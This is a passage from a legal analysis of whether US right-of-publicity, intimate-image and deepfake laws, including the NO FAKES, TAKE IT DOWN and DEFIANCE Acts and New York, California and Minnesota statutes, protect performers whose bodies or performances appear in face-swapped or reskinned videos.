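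In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), by contrast, a clothing retailer used old photographs of the plaintiffs to give its catalogue a surfing theme, and their claims survived. The general rule is that a publicity claim can go ahead if somebody uses a likeness in advertising or on merchandise, but not if the plaintiff is really trying to control the photograph or recording. Hsu treated Young's claim like those in *Downing*, and the Ninth Circuit agreed because the stamped clips advertised a subscription.

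Someone who reposts Davis's video with a new face and sells nothing has copied and altered a video, which copyright law covers, so a court following *Maloney* could well dismiss her publicity claim. Davis can at least turn to copyright, because she filmed the video herself. A porn performer may not have that option if a studio owns the footage, and she could lose her state claim because of the studio's copyright.

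A right of publicity claim can fail even when the use is an advertisement. *Court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented to being in ad*, by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), describes a model's suit over "Hot Girl Summer" swimwear advertisements. The judge reasoned that the model had collaborated in making a copyrighted advertisement and could not use the right of publicity to stop its use for its intended purpose, even if she also had a contractual dispute about where the pictures could appear. A different appeals court had allowed a similar claim in *Toney v. L'Oreal* (2005), when a company kept using a model's picture after her permission expired, but the judge thought that decision conflicted with Ninth Circuit precedent.

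Source persons also agreed to the original recording, so a defendant might cite this ruling against them. They could reasonably reply that the swimwear model appeared in the kind of advertisement she had posed for, whereas adding a film star's face to a porn scene falls outside the scene's intended purpose.

### Can a performer own the whole act?

In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court protected a performance without asking whether anyone might mistake the performer for somebody else. Hugo Zacchini was a "human cannonball" whose act lasted about 15 seconds. In 1972 a television reporter filmed all of it at an Ohio fair, although Zacchini had asked him not to, and the station showed it on the news. The Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not protect the station from a claim under Ohio law. The majority reasoned that people who could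 watch the entire act free at home would have less reason to pay to see it.

That seems closer to Krogstad's complaint than anything in the cases about recognition. The rabbit performed his dance, and viewers who saw the rabbit's version might not look for the original. The comedian Julia Jasunas could make the argument even more directly, because she posts clips to sell tickets.

However, the Court decided only that Ohio *could* protect Zacchini's act, not that every state must. The station had shown Zacchini himself, so the Court did not need to decide whether another figure copying his movements would count as his act. The preemption rule applied in *Laws* and *Maloney* also took effect in January 1978, a few months after the decision, and Zacchini's live act was not a recorded work protected by federal copyright. Krogstad's dance does exist on video, so a judge could accept that the rabbit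 took his whole act and still rule that he must bring a copyright claim instead.

### Is a rabbit more transformative than a new face?

If a publicity claim gets that far, transformative use is a better defence in Case C than in Case B. NeoCortext relied on *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), in which California's highest court protected a comic that turned two musicians into half-worm villains, and on a similar case about a video game. Hsu found both cases different because Reface altered actual pictures of Young, while the defendants in those cases had made artistic renditions. Davis's editor in Case B also kept real footage. The rabbit's maker drew an entirely new figure, so Case C looks more like *Winter*.

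Krogstad could reply by citing a Ninth Circuit decision about college athletes in a video game. The court refused to accept transformative use as a matter of law because the game copied the athletes' physical characteristics and showed them playing the sport they were known for. The rabbit also did what Krogstad is known for, but it had none of his physical characteristics.

The defence also protects a work whose value does not come mainly from the celebrity's fame. Reskinned videos rarely get their value from anyone's fame, because the editor has hidden who performed in them. Davis might therefore lose this argument even if her talent was the only reason to watch the video. This part of the defence fits source persons badly because California courts developed the test for people who sell pictures of stars, not for people who want a stranger's performance.

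A recent appeal also favours people who make fictional characters. Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* describes *Hara v. Netflix*, decided on 20 March 2026. The drag performer Vicky Vox claimed that a character in the animated series *Q-Force* copied her likeness. The court ordered the trial judge to grant Netflix's anti-SLAPP motion. The ruling may not extend to reskinning, because the character was one of five drag queens in a short scene, whereas the whole rabbit video came from Krogstad's performance. But it suggests that performers have a weak claim when a character in a larger creative work only generally resembles them.

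### The easier case in Arizona

In January 2026, three women known as M.G., H.R. and H.B. sued several men and companies in Arizona over a business called AI ModelForge. According to Perez Law Group's *Complaint and Petition for Damages*, the men took photographs from the women's Instagram accounts and used AI to generate lifelike copies of them. The men allegedly posted suggestive videos of the copies to attract viewers to paid porn pages, then sold courses in the method and access to an AI generator called CreatorCore. One video had more than 16 million views. The women's lawyers allege that by August 2025, CreatorCore had over 8,000 subscribers, who had made more than 500,000 images and videos.

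The suit's 17 counts include violation of Arizona's judge-made right of publicity, false light, defamation, unjust enrichment and negligence. The publicity count looks strong if the women can prove the facts. Perez Law Group repeatedly calls the figures "indistinguishable AI copies" and argues that the business needed them to be, because subscribers would have stopped believing in a woman whose looks changed between videos. People who knew the plaintiffs recognised them in July 2025. The commercial use is also obvious, since pictures of M.G. and H.B. appear on CreatorCore's home page and the company offers a ready-made copy of H.R. for sale.

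None of the women was a celebrity. M.G., who worked as a personal assistant and waited tables at weekends, told Ars Technica that she used Instagram to share her life with the people closest to her (*Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds to create AI*, 2026). If the publicity count succeeds, it would help ordinary people whose likeness remains after the edit.

It would help source persons much less. The YouTube tutorial that 404 Media found teaches a similar business in which the editor keeps a stranger's video but replaces her face. A woman whose video was used this way could not call the result an indistinguishable copy of herself, and her friends might never recognise her in it.

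The Arizona case had produced no ruling on these points by spring 2026. The defendants had not responded to the suit when Axios published *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* on 18 March 2026.

### What the NO FAKES Act would count as a replica

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would give everyone, not only celebrities, a national right against unauthorised "digital replicas". Senators introduced the current version on 20 May 2026. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June and sent an amended text to the full Senate on 24 June. At that time, no House committee had worked through the companion bill, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site.

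Under the amended text, a digital replica is a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The replica can appear in a work in which the person never performed, or in a version of a real performance if "the fundamental character of the performance or appearance has been materially altered."

Altered footage can therefore be covered, but only if the source person is still identifiable in the result. This requirement removes much of the protection for source persons, because they may not be recognisable after a face swap. An obvious use for the provision on altered performances is a real interview in which AI has changed the speaker's words, since the speaker is still recognisable.

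In Case B, an editor could argue that no part of the video is both computer-generated and identifiable as Davis. Her voice and body make her identifiable, but they come from the original recording, and the computer-generated face isn't hers.

Her best answer is that the "representation" is the edited video as a whole, which is newly created, partly made by AI, and identifies her by her voice. This seems the better reading, because the bill expressly covers versions of real recordings, and such a version would normally contain some of the original. She would still need to show that the new face materially alters the "fundamental character" of her performance or appearance. Her words and gestures are unchanged, so she should rely on "appearance". The editor's argument still has some basis, and adding a sentence to the definition could settle the question.

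In Case A, the person whose face was added has a straightforward claim, since the video realistically shows her in a scene where she never appeared. The source person's claim again depends on her tattoo. The bill does not define "visual likeness", and a court could reasonably decide that a distinctive body qualifies. But an unmarked body under another woman's face is hard to call "readily identifiable".

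Case C almost certainly fails because a dancing rabbit is not a highly realistic representation of Krogstad, and movement is neither a voice nor a visual likeness.

Contracts could defeat some claims that fit the definition. The bill would require any future licence from a living person to be written and signed, and to describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. The licence would normally last no more than ten years. These rules would prevent the kind of blanket permission that porn performers once gave for any technology discovered later. But the U.S. Senate text imposes no liability for conduct covered by a contract made before the bill becomes law. A studio with an old blanket contract could argue that it may still swap a performer's face.

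The definition also excludes sampling, remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has authorised. A studio might stretch the word "remixing" to cover a face swap, so performers who don't own their footage have reason to want this exclusion narrowed.

### Takedown under the bill

Under the bill, people could sue anyone who made an unauthorised replica of them public, if the publisher knew what it was or deliberately avoided finding out. Making a replica in private would not create liability. An individual found liable would owe at least $5,000 per work, and labelling the video as AI-generated would be no defence. The bill also covers products designed mainly to make replicas of specifically identified people, so it probably would not cover general reskinning tools.

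Most source persons would presumably start with a takedown notice. They would have to identify themselves and the video, sign the notice, and declare a good-faith belief that the video is an unauthorised replica and that no exception applies. The platform would then have to remove the video as soon as technologically and practically feasible. A site built around users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the reported video's digital fingerprint. The sender could ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the platform to identify an anonymous uploader.

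The fingerprint rule would catch copies of the reported edit but not necessarily a second edit with another face, because the U.S. Senate definition requires a fingerprint that is unique to a specific piece of material. Takedown Piracy's fingerprints survive a face swap, so they can be used to find videos made from the original footage, but nothing in the bill requires platforms to look for those videos.

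Sending a notice also carries a risk, because a person who knowingly misrepresents a video as an unauthorised replica would owe $25,000, or the actual losses and legal costs if those are greater. Failing to consider the question in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. A performer with a visible tattoo faces little risk, but one who says only that the body looks like hers might want to consult a lawyer before signing.

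If the platform refuses, its liability may be modest. A platform that has registered an agent to receive notices would owe only actual damages if it had an "objectively reasonable belief" that the material was not a replica. A platform could easily hold that belief about a video that shows someone else's face.

### State replica laws

The bill would override state claims about replicas in expressive works, except for claims that already existed on 2 January 2025 and statutes specifically about sexually explicit replicas. The first exception would preserve California's right of publicity and several newer laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended that state's publicity statute to a person's real or simulated voice, which could help in Case B if listeners can tell whose voice it is. Illinois added digital replicas to its publicity statute the same year. California and New York have focused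 their replica laws on performers' contracts and replicas of the dead, so those laws offer less to a living creator whose video a stranger has copied.

These laws all concern a person whom others can recognise. None gives Krogstad an obvious right in his movements alone. The federal bill might allow a state to create such a right, because it would override only claims about voice and visual likeness in connection with a replica as the bill defines it. If the rabbit is not a replica, a state law protecting the dance would seem to fall outside the override, although copyright preemption would remain a problem.

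### The free-speech objections

The committee's vote was unanimous, but Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, according to *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, an account of the meeting by the consultancy Cogent Strategies. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, oppose the bill. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that critics fear a "heckler's veto", in which anyone can get a video they dislike removed by complaining. Amy Bos of NetChoice called the penalties a "dangerous financial incentive" for platforms to take down lawful material.

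The bill does give platforms an incentive to remove lawful material. A platform that has made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work for leaving a replica up, but nothing comparable for removing a lawful parody. The sponsors answer that the bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, among other uses, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, adds that the 2026 version lets uploaders send a counter-notice to protect their free speech.

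That reply is only partly convincing. An uploader would have to sign the counter-notice in front of a notary, give contact details, make a statement under penalty of perjury and agree to face a lawsuit. Even then the platform would not have to restore the video, and if it chose to, it would have to wait at least 14 days. A film studio could manage that, but somebody who made a topical joke about a politician probably wouldn't bother. But people who reskin videos for money are also unlikely to give their names to a notary, so the same burden would help Davis keep a copy offline.

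Extending the bill to unrecognisable source persons would strengthen the objection. Anyone may learn a dance from a video and perform it, and a general right in movement would threaten that freedom. A narrower rule could apply only when someone feeds a performer's own footage into software and publishes the result. It would cover the rabbit's maker but not a teenager who copies the steps at home. Parody would still need an exception, and so might an animator who uses a few seconds of a stranger's walk as reference, but a court could decide most cases by comparing the original footage with the published result.

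## Do US federal intimate image laws protect the person whose body is shown?

Unlike publicity law, laws against NCII do not require a victim to show that anyone used her identity to sell something. Two US federal laws could apply to Case A, the sexual video in which another real person's face replaces the source person's. One makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, and the other lets victims sue. Both might protect a woman whose private recording has been altered, if a tattoo or similar feature still identifies her. They are unlikely to help a porn performer much, because both exclude most material that people choose to make for sale. Neither law covers Cases B and C, because nothing in them is sexual.

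### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes a crime

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on 19 May 2025. It created one crime for authentic intimate images and another for "digital forgeries", which are realistic intimate images made or altered with technology. If the person shown is an adult, a prosecutor has to prove everything in the relevant column beyond a reasonable doubt.

| | Authentic images | Digital forgeries |
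|---|---|---|
| What the defendant knowingly published online | An intimate image of an identifiable person | An intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with technology, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from an authentic image of that person |
| Privacy or consent | The defendant knew, or should have known, that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained the image | She did not consent to its publication |
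| Earlier exposure | She had not voluntarily exposed what it shows "in a public or commercial setting" | The same |
| Public concern | What it shows is not a matter of public concern | The same |
| Harm | The publication harmed her, or the defendant intended harm | The same |

Either crime carries up to two years in prison. The Act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

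Some of these elements are easily met in Case A. A sex scene is plainly intimate, and an unknown woman's sex life is not normally a matter of public concern. Posting the scene on a porn site would count as publishing it, although the Act does not define "publish" and the Congressional Research Service suggests in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that sending an image to one person might not count.

This Act's harm requirement is also easier to meet than Eric Goldman's warning about intent might suggest, because actual harm is enough. That harm can be psychological, financial or reputational, and Jennifer's account of her trauma would be good evidence of it.

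The word "knowingly" could matter more. Courts often apply it to the later parts of an offence as well, so a prosecutor might have to show that the uploader knew a second woman was in the video. The person who made the swap knew this, but someone who only reposted the video might have believed that the film star was the only woman in it.

### Can a body make her identifiable?

To be an "identifiable individual" under the Act, a person must appear "in whole or in part" in the image, and her "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" must be displayed in connection with it. The definition gives a unique birthmark as an example, so a distinctive tattoo should qualify even if the only face in the video is someone else's.

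Without a tattoo, the source person would have to argue that her build, her posture or the remaining edges of her own face count as her "likeness". *Cohen*, the case of the mother and daughter photographed from behind, gives her some support, but it was a civil case about an advertisement. A criminal conviction here would require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and under the rule of lenity, courts tend to resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

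Putting her name in the video's title may not be enough to identify her either. The 2022 federal law that lets victims sue allows a person to be identified by "information displayed in connection with" an image. Congress used a similar definition in a 2025 law but left those words out, so a court could reasonably infer that a name alone does not count under the newer law. A before-and-after thumbnail would be better evidence because it would display her own face beside the altered video.

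### The video has to look like *her*

For a tattooed source person, the video must still meet the definition of a digital forgery. A reasonable person who views the video "as a whole" must find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". A good face swap easily meets that test for the woman whose face the editor added, but it fails for the source person because the result looks like a genuine video of someone else.

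The performer's tattoo might even count against her here. A follower who recognises it probably knows her face too, and can therefore see that the face in the video isn't hers. Identifying her by the tattoo would then also show that the video is not an authentic one of her.

A prosecutor could argue that the test is only about realism, but a court that applied the rule of lenity would probably reject the argument. The argument is a sensible account of the test's purpose, since Congress presumably wanted to leave out cartoons and crude collages. A convincing face swap is neither, and the body looks authentic because it is real. But this reading gives no effect to the words "of the individual", and "as a whole" makes it hard to judge the body without the face.

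### Could the body count as an authentic image?

The prosecutor could instead charge the uploader with publishing an authentic intimate image of the source person. That offence has no resemblance test, and even with a new face, the video shows her real body during sex she really had. If a man posts a private video of his former girlfriend with her face blurred but her tattoo visible, he has still published an intimate image of her. It is hard to see why replacing her face with somebody else's should put him in a better position.

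The wording could support this approach. "Authentic" appears in the offence's title, but the description of the crime refers only to "an intimate visual depiction". A defendant would answer that Congress created a separate crime for altered images and must have meant them to be charged under it. However, the Congressional Research Service observes that the Act defines a digital forgery as a *type* of intimate visual depiction, so the two categories seem to overlap. If they do, one video can be both an authentic image of the woman whose body it shows and a forgery of the woman whose face it shows. This seems the better reading, but it would help a source person only if a judge accepted it.

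The Act would help most with a private recording. For example, a woman makes a sexual video for her partner, and after they separate he replaces her face and posts it. He knew the video was private, and she had never shown it in a public or commercial setting. He can't defend himself by arguing that she agreed to the filming or sent him the file, because under the Act neither fact establishes consent to publication. If her tattoo is visible, she has about as strong a case as a source person can have under the Act.

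Even then, he might avoid liability, because the Act exempts anyone who publishes an intimate image "of himself or herself" engaged in nudity or sexually explicit conduct. If he also appears in the video, he could claim to be publishing an image of himself, and the exemption does not say that everyone else in the image must consent. A court should resist that reading, because it would protect many of the former partners the Act was meant to punish.

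### The exclusion of commercial material

Porn performers face a bigger obstacle, because neither crime applies to what a person has voluntarily exposed "in a public or commercial setting". Jennifer made her videos for publication, so her body and the sex in them seem to fall within the exclusion. Prosecutors would also find it difficult to show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, as the offence for authentic images requires.

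Jennifer could argue that she never exposed "what is depicted" in the deepfake, because it shows another woman in her scene. That is a good argument for the other woman, who exposed nothing. It may also work for a performer whose face somebody has put into a scene she would have refused to film. Octavia Red, for example, told MIT Technology Review that she does not do anal scenes but is sure there are many deepfakes of her doing them. Jennifer is in the reverse position, because she did expose the parts of the video that show her, and the added part shows someone else.

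The argument is also hard to reconcile with calling the video an authentic image. The prosecutor would avoid the resemblance test by saying that the deepfake shows Jennifer's real body in a real scene, but would then have to avoid the exclusion by saying that it shows something she never did.

Some cases involving performers fall outside the exclusion. A video that a performer made for her partner is still private. If someone forced her to perform, she did not expose herself voluntarily, and the same may be true if someone tricked her into it. A creator who sells videos only to subscribers is more likely to lose her case, because a paid subscription page looks like a commercial setting even though she controls who can watch.

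Lawyers and journalists have noted that the Act may not cover both people in a face swap. 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind*, which predates the Act, warned that "there are at least two people in every deepfake", and that the one whose face is replaced is almost always a porn worker. C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims of online abuse, says in its guide to the Act that protection "remains uncertain" for people whose bodies appear without their faces. A law professor quoted by MIT Technology Review calls performers the "forgotten victims" of sexual deepfakes. C.A. Goldberg's doubt is about whether anyone can recognise the person, which a tattoo could sometimes settle, but the exclusion would still be a problem for most performers.

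Some exclusion makes sense because, without one, a person who reposted a clip from a commercial porn film could be committing a federal sex-related crime, when the wrong is closer to piracy. That reasoning is strongest for unaltered clips. Jennifer's complaint is that somebody used her body to humiliate another woman, not that strangers saw it, but the exclusion covers both. Congress could limit the exclusion to unaltered footage. It would also need to change the resemblance test, which performers would otherwise still fail.

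### Whom prosecutors have counted as victims

A court that convicts someone under the Act must order restitution, so a source person has a practical reason to want prosecutors to treat her as a victim. So far, prosecutors do not seem to have done so.

Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* reports that federal prosecutors had charged three people with crimes under the Act by July 2026. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first to be convicted, after pleading guilty on 7 April 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he harassed at least six women with nude images, some real and some AI-generated. He sent one woman's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone.

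On 8 September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). That figure overstates the Act's penalties, because he also pleaded guilty to two counts of cyberstalking and to producing obscene material about child sexual abuse. The single count of publishing digital forgeries of adults could account for at most two of those years.

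Some details of the case hint that the fakes used other real people's bodies. Beck writes that one victim thought the body in the fake videos did not look like hers. It may have belonged to another real woman, or the software may have invented it. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Strahler put the faces of local boys onto "the bodies of other adults or children". In its announcement, the department gives no further detail about who those people were and does not describe them as victims. That conduct falls mainly under the child abuse charge, because the Act leaves such material to other laws.

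On 20 May 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn announced separate charges against the other two defendants, Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, Shannon published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and Hernandez published about 113 albums depicting about 50. The charges were allegations at that point. The department counts the women depicted as the victims, which in a face swap means the women whose faces appear.

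Hernandez's albums may not involve any source persons. They allegedly begin with ordinary pictures of identifiable women, which then turn into sexual deepfakes. One set allegedly began with graduation photographs from a high school yearbook. Nudify apps alter pictures in a similar way. Shannon's alleged victims include actresses, singers and politicians, so his albums could contain older-style face swaps, but the announcement does not describe how he made them.

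The government has also used the Act against websites, seizing CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com in June 2026 after Italian authorities drew attention to them. Beck's list of the kinds of women whose images the sites carried again covers people whose faces made the images worth publishing, including politicians, journalists, athletes, royalty and several countries' first ladies.

Prosecutors understandably concentrate on the people whose faces are shown. A recognisable face identifies the victim and makes the resemblance test easy to meet. Adding a performer whose body is shown to the charges would require a court to decide several new questions, and would have little effect on a sentence that already depends largely on the other victims.

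### Can she sue instead?

The Act gives victims no right to sue, as Rosen (2025) points out in a law review note. But since 2022 a separate federal law, 15 U.S.C. 6851, has let people sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them without consent. Congress passed it as part of a renewal of the Violence Against Women Act. A successful plaintiff can recover either actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs.

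The federal civil claim suits a source person better than the criminal law in some ways. She does not need to prove harm or an intent to cause it, only that the person who disclosed the image knew she had not consented or recklessly ignored that possibility. The words around the image can also identify her, so a performer without an identifying mark such as a tattoo could rely on an upload that names her in its title. She probably could not do that under the criminal law.

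The 2022 law does not mention altered images, so it is unclear whether it covers them. The Congressional Research Service sets out arguments on both sides. Congress used separate terms for intimate images and forgeries when it created the 2025 crimes but did not add forgeries to the 2022 law, which suggests that people can sue only over real images. But if a forgery is a type of intimate image, the 2022 law may have covered forgeries from the start. The National Association of Attorneys General repeated both arguments in August 2025 and described the question as unsettled.

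This dispute is mainly about the woman whose face the editor added. The source person might win even if the narrower view is right, because the law protects someone whose body appears in the image, in whole or in part, and the body in the video is really hers. The uploader would say that the edit makes the entire video artificial. The source person could answer that replacing her face is like blurring it, which would not stop the video from being an intimate image of her.

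But this law has its own exclusion for "commercial pornographic content", unless someone produced it through force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion of the person shown. Jennifer could not use the law against an unaltered copy of one of her videos. Whether she could use it against an altered copy is less certain, because the law does not specify which version must be commercial. She could argue that the image at issue is the deepfake, and that a stranger who gives it away has not published anything commercial.

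That argument would make an uploader who charges for the altered copy safer than one who posts it for free, because the exclusion would depend on how the copy was distributed. A judge might avoid this awkward result by asking whether the original footage was commercial, and Jennifer would then lose. The exception for fraud probably would not help her, because although the editor may have misled viewers about whose body they were seeing, nobody had to deceive Jennifer to produce the original scene.

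### What the DEFIANCE Act would change

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would settle the argument about altered images by adding "intimate digital forgeries" to the 2022 law. A victim could sue a person who shared a forgery, made or kept one intending to share it, or asked for one and received it. She could sometimes sue over a forgery that its maker kept private. Labelling the video as fake would not be a defence.

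The bill's introductory findings mention forgeries that put one person's face on the body of another, who may be "real or fictitious". They then describe the harm to the people "depicted" in forgeries, who lose control over their "likeness and identity", but they don't mention any harm to a real person whose body is used.

The definitions only partly help the woman whose body is shown. As under the existing civil law, she could be identifiable from a tattoo or from accompanying information, such as her name in the title. A forgery must also falsely represent the person, or the sexual content, "in whole or in part", and a video that gives her another woman's face arguably does represent her falsely in part. But it must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the identifiable individual", the same test that causes her trouble under the criminal law. Even if the title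 identifies her, the face does not look like hers.

She could still bring the existing type of claim and argue that the video contains a real intimate image of her. The bill might make that slightly harder, because a defendant could say that Congress had created a special claim for altered images and that she was trying to avoid its resemblance test. She would give the same reply as in a criminal case, that the categories overlap because the bill also defines a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction.

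The bill extends the commercial exclusion to forgeries, so performers would face it whichever claim they chose. Read literally, the extension could even protect a business that sells deepfakes of celebrities. A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by treating the unauthorised use of a face as a kind of misrepresentation. A performer who agreed to the original scene would find it harder to make the same argument about her body.

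If she did qualify, the bill would offer more than the present law. The fixed award would still be $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits, which might be worth more if a deepfake had earned a lot. The court could also award punitive damages, order the defendant to delete the video and let her sue under a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from the time she could reasonably have discovered the violation. That would matter to someone like Jennifer, who found the deepfake only by chance, about a decade after she shot the original.

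The DEFIANCE Act may not become law in this Congress. An earlier version stalled in the House of Representatives after July 2024, and this one has stalled there too. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which tracks where members of Congress stand, lists the bill as "held at the desk", meaning that the House has received it but not sent it to a committee. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before its December break.

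## Which US state deepfake laws protect a performer whose footage was altered?

A porn performer has a better argument under New York's deepfake law than under either federal law. New York's definition of a victim includes someone whose real performance was later altered, and the law doesn't exclude commercial pornography. California's law had a similar definition until the state removed it in 2025.

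These laws cover only sexual material, so they don't apply to Cases B and C, even if the account that posts the video also advertises adult content.

### The two victims in New York's definition

Section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law lets a "depicted individual" sue over sexually explicit deepfakes. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 52-C*, this is a person who appears, "as a result of digitization", to be doing one of two things:

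- giving a performance that they never gave
- performing in something that they really did perform, but that someone then altered "to be in violation of this section".

These seem to match the two women in Case A. The film star never performed the scene. Jennifer did perform it, and the editor then altered it by replacing her face. No federal law comes as close to describing a source person.

A defendant could argue that Jennifer does not appear in the video "as a result of digitization", because a camera filmed her and the software only hid her. New York's main definition of digitization supports this argument. It covers showing another human being's nude body parts, or computer-generated ones, as the depicted individual's, and showing the depicted individual in sex she did not have. In a face swap, the film star is the depicted individual, and Jennifer is the other human being whose body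 the editor used.

However, under New York's law, digitization "may also mean" using software or AI, including "adapting, modifying, manipulating, or altering a realistic depiction". Replacing a face clearly fits those words. Jennifer could then argue that digitization produced the altered performance, and that she is still performing in it.

The words "to be in violation of this section" make Jennifer's claim harder because they suggest that the alteration must turn an acceptable performance into an unlawful one, as when an editor makes an actress who was clothed in a love scene appear nude. Jennifer's scene was already explicit. She could reply that the violation is publishing explicit material without the depicted person's consent, so an altered version that she never agreed to is enough. Legislators probably had the clothed actress in mind, but the wording doesn't limit the claim to cases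 like hers.

Jennifer may also need to be identifiable in the altered footage. Section 52-c never uses the word "identifiable", and a matching file can show whether she "actually performed" the scene. But she must also *appear* to be performing, and a viewer may see only the film star. In *Cohen*, New York's highest court required recognisability under a privacy statute that did not mention it either. If a court did the same here, a visible tattoo should satisfy it. Without one, Jennifer would have to persuade the judge that proof of the footage's origin is enough.

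If she got past these problems, the rest of the law would favor her. A person can consent only by signing a plain-language agreement that generally describes the explicit material and the work that will include it. A release for the original scene would be unlikely to describe a deepfake with somebody else's face. She also would not have to prove that the uploader knew she had not consented, only that the uploader should have known.

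Jennifer could still miss the deadline to sue, which is three years after publication or one year after she discovered the deepfake or reasonably should have, whichever is later. She found it in 2023, so she will probably be too late by the end of 2026 unless someone publishes it again.

### What California removed

California's 2019 law let people sue if they appeared in an "altered depiction", its term for a real performance that someone had later altered. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) sets out that wording and the proposed replacement. The governor signed the final version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), on 13 October 2025. The new law drops the term and defines a depicted individual as anyone "who is portrayed in sexually explicit material".

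Other definitions narrow that language, which sounds broad enough to cover any porn performer. The material must be "created or substantially altered through digitization", and California has no equivalent of New York's extra sentence about software. California defines digitization only as giving the depicted individual a nude body that is not hers or showing her in sex she did not have, and neither happened to Jennifer.

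Jennifer would have to argue that the video has two depicted individuals. On that reading, the film star's face makes the video digitized material, and Jennifer can sue because it also portrays her. The text just about allows this, but the definitions refer throughout to "the depicted individual", which most naturally means the person suing. The committee's analysis also describes the existing law as one for people who "falsely appear" in material they did not perform.

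The drafting history helps Jennifer a little. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) summarises the new definition as covering someone portrayed in explicit material "as a result of digitization". The enacted definition does not contain those words. Jennifer could argue that their absence makes the definition broader, while a defendant could argue that the summary shows what legislators thought they were passing.

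The committee does not explain why the bill removed the "altered depiction" wording. It says the bill "fortifies existing law", mostly against nudify apps, so it seems unlikely that anyone meant to take a claim away from performers. Its background discussion quotes a privacy expert on deepfakes that put a famous woman's face on "another woman's body", but does not consider whether the other woman might need protection. Whatever the intent, a court would probably reject Jennifer's claim under the current wording. A performer whose altered video appeared before the change took effect in January 2026 might have a better chance if the court applied the old definition.

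California's separate law for real intimate images requires that the person who distributed the image knew the plaintiff reasonably expected it to stay private. Like the federal offence for authentic images, it may help with a private recording but not with Jennifer's videos.

### A law about newly exposed bodies

Minnesota's 2026 ban on AI "nudification" regulates the tools instead. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic nudified images of people. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the first such ban in the country.

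The definition, quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), requires that the image show an intimate part that an original image of an identifiable individual did not show, and that it be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the part belongs to that individual. A film star whose face an AI tool adds to a porn scene meets both conditions. The woman who performed the scene meets neither, because the original video already showed her body and viewers now think it is someone else's.

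The state's brief says the purpose is to stop images of intimate parts that people "did not themselves choose to present to the world in a particular image". Jennifer could say the same about the deepfake, since she chose to show her body in her own video but not in this one. But the definition covers only newly exposed parts, so it does not protect that choice.

None of these laws expressly says that one image can have two victims. New York's comes closest.

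| Law | Protected person | Identification test | Commercial sexual content | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 52-c | Someone falsely shown performing, or someone whose real performance an editor altered | No express test, but the person must "appear" to be performing | No exclusion | Compensation, punitive damages, court orders, legal costs |
| California, section 1708.86, before 2026 | The same two groups | The same | No exclusion | Defendant's gains, plus actual losses or $1,500 to $30,000 (up to $150,000 for malice); punitive damages, court orders, legal costs |
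| California, section 1708.86, now | Someone "portrayed" in explicit material that digitization created or altered | No express test, but the material must show the person | No exclusion | The same, but with fixed sums of $1,500 to $50,000 (up to $250,000 for malice) |
| Minnesota, nudification ban (on hold) | Someone whom AI appears to undress | The person must be identifiable, and a reasonable viewer must believe the body part is theirs | Parts already visible in the original do not count | Victims can sue; civil penalties up to $500,000 |

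### *Tranchin v. EBY*

A lawsuit over an underwear advertisement shows which altered performances these laws fit best. Molly Tranchin, a Dallas influencer with 400,000 followers, presents herself as a health-conscious, family-friendly mother of three. *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company's Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post* (Casady, 2026) reports that she had been a paid ambassador for the apparel company EBY since May 2024.

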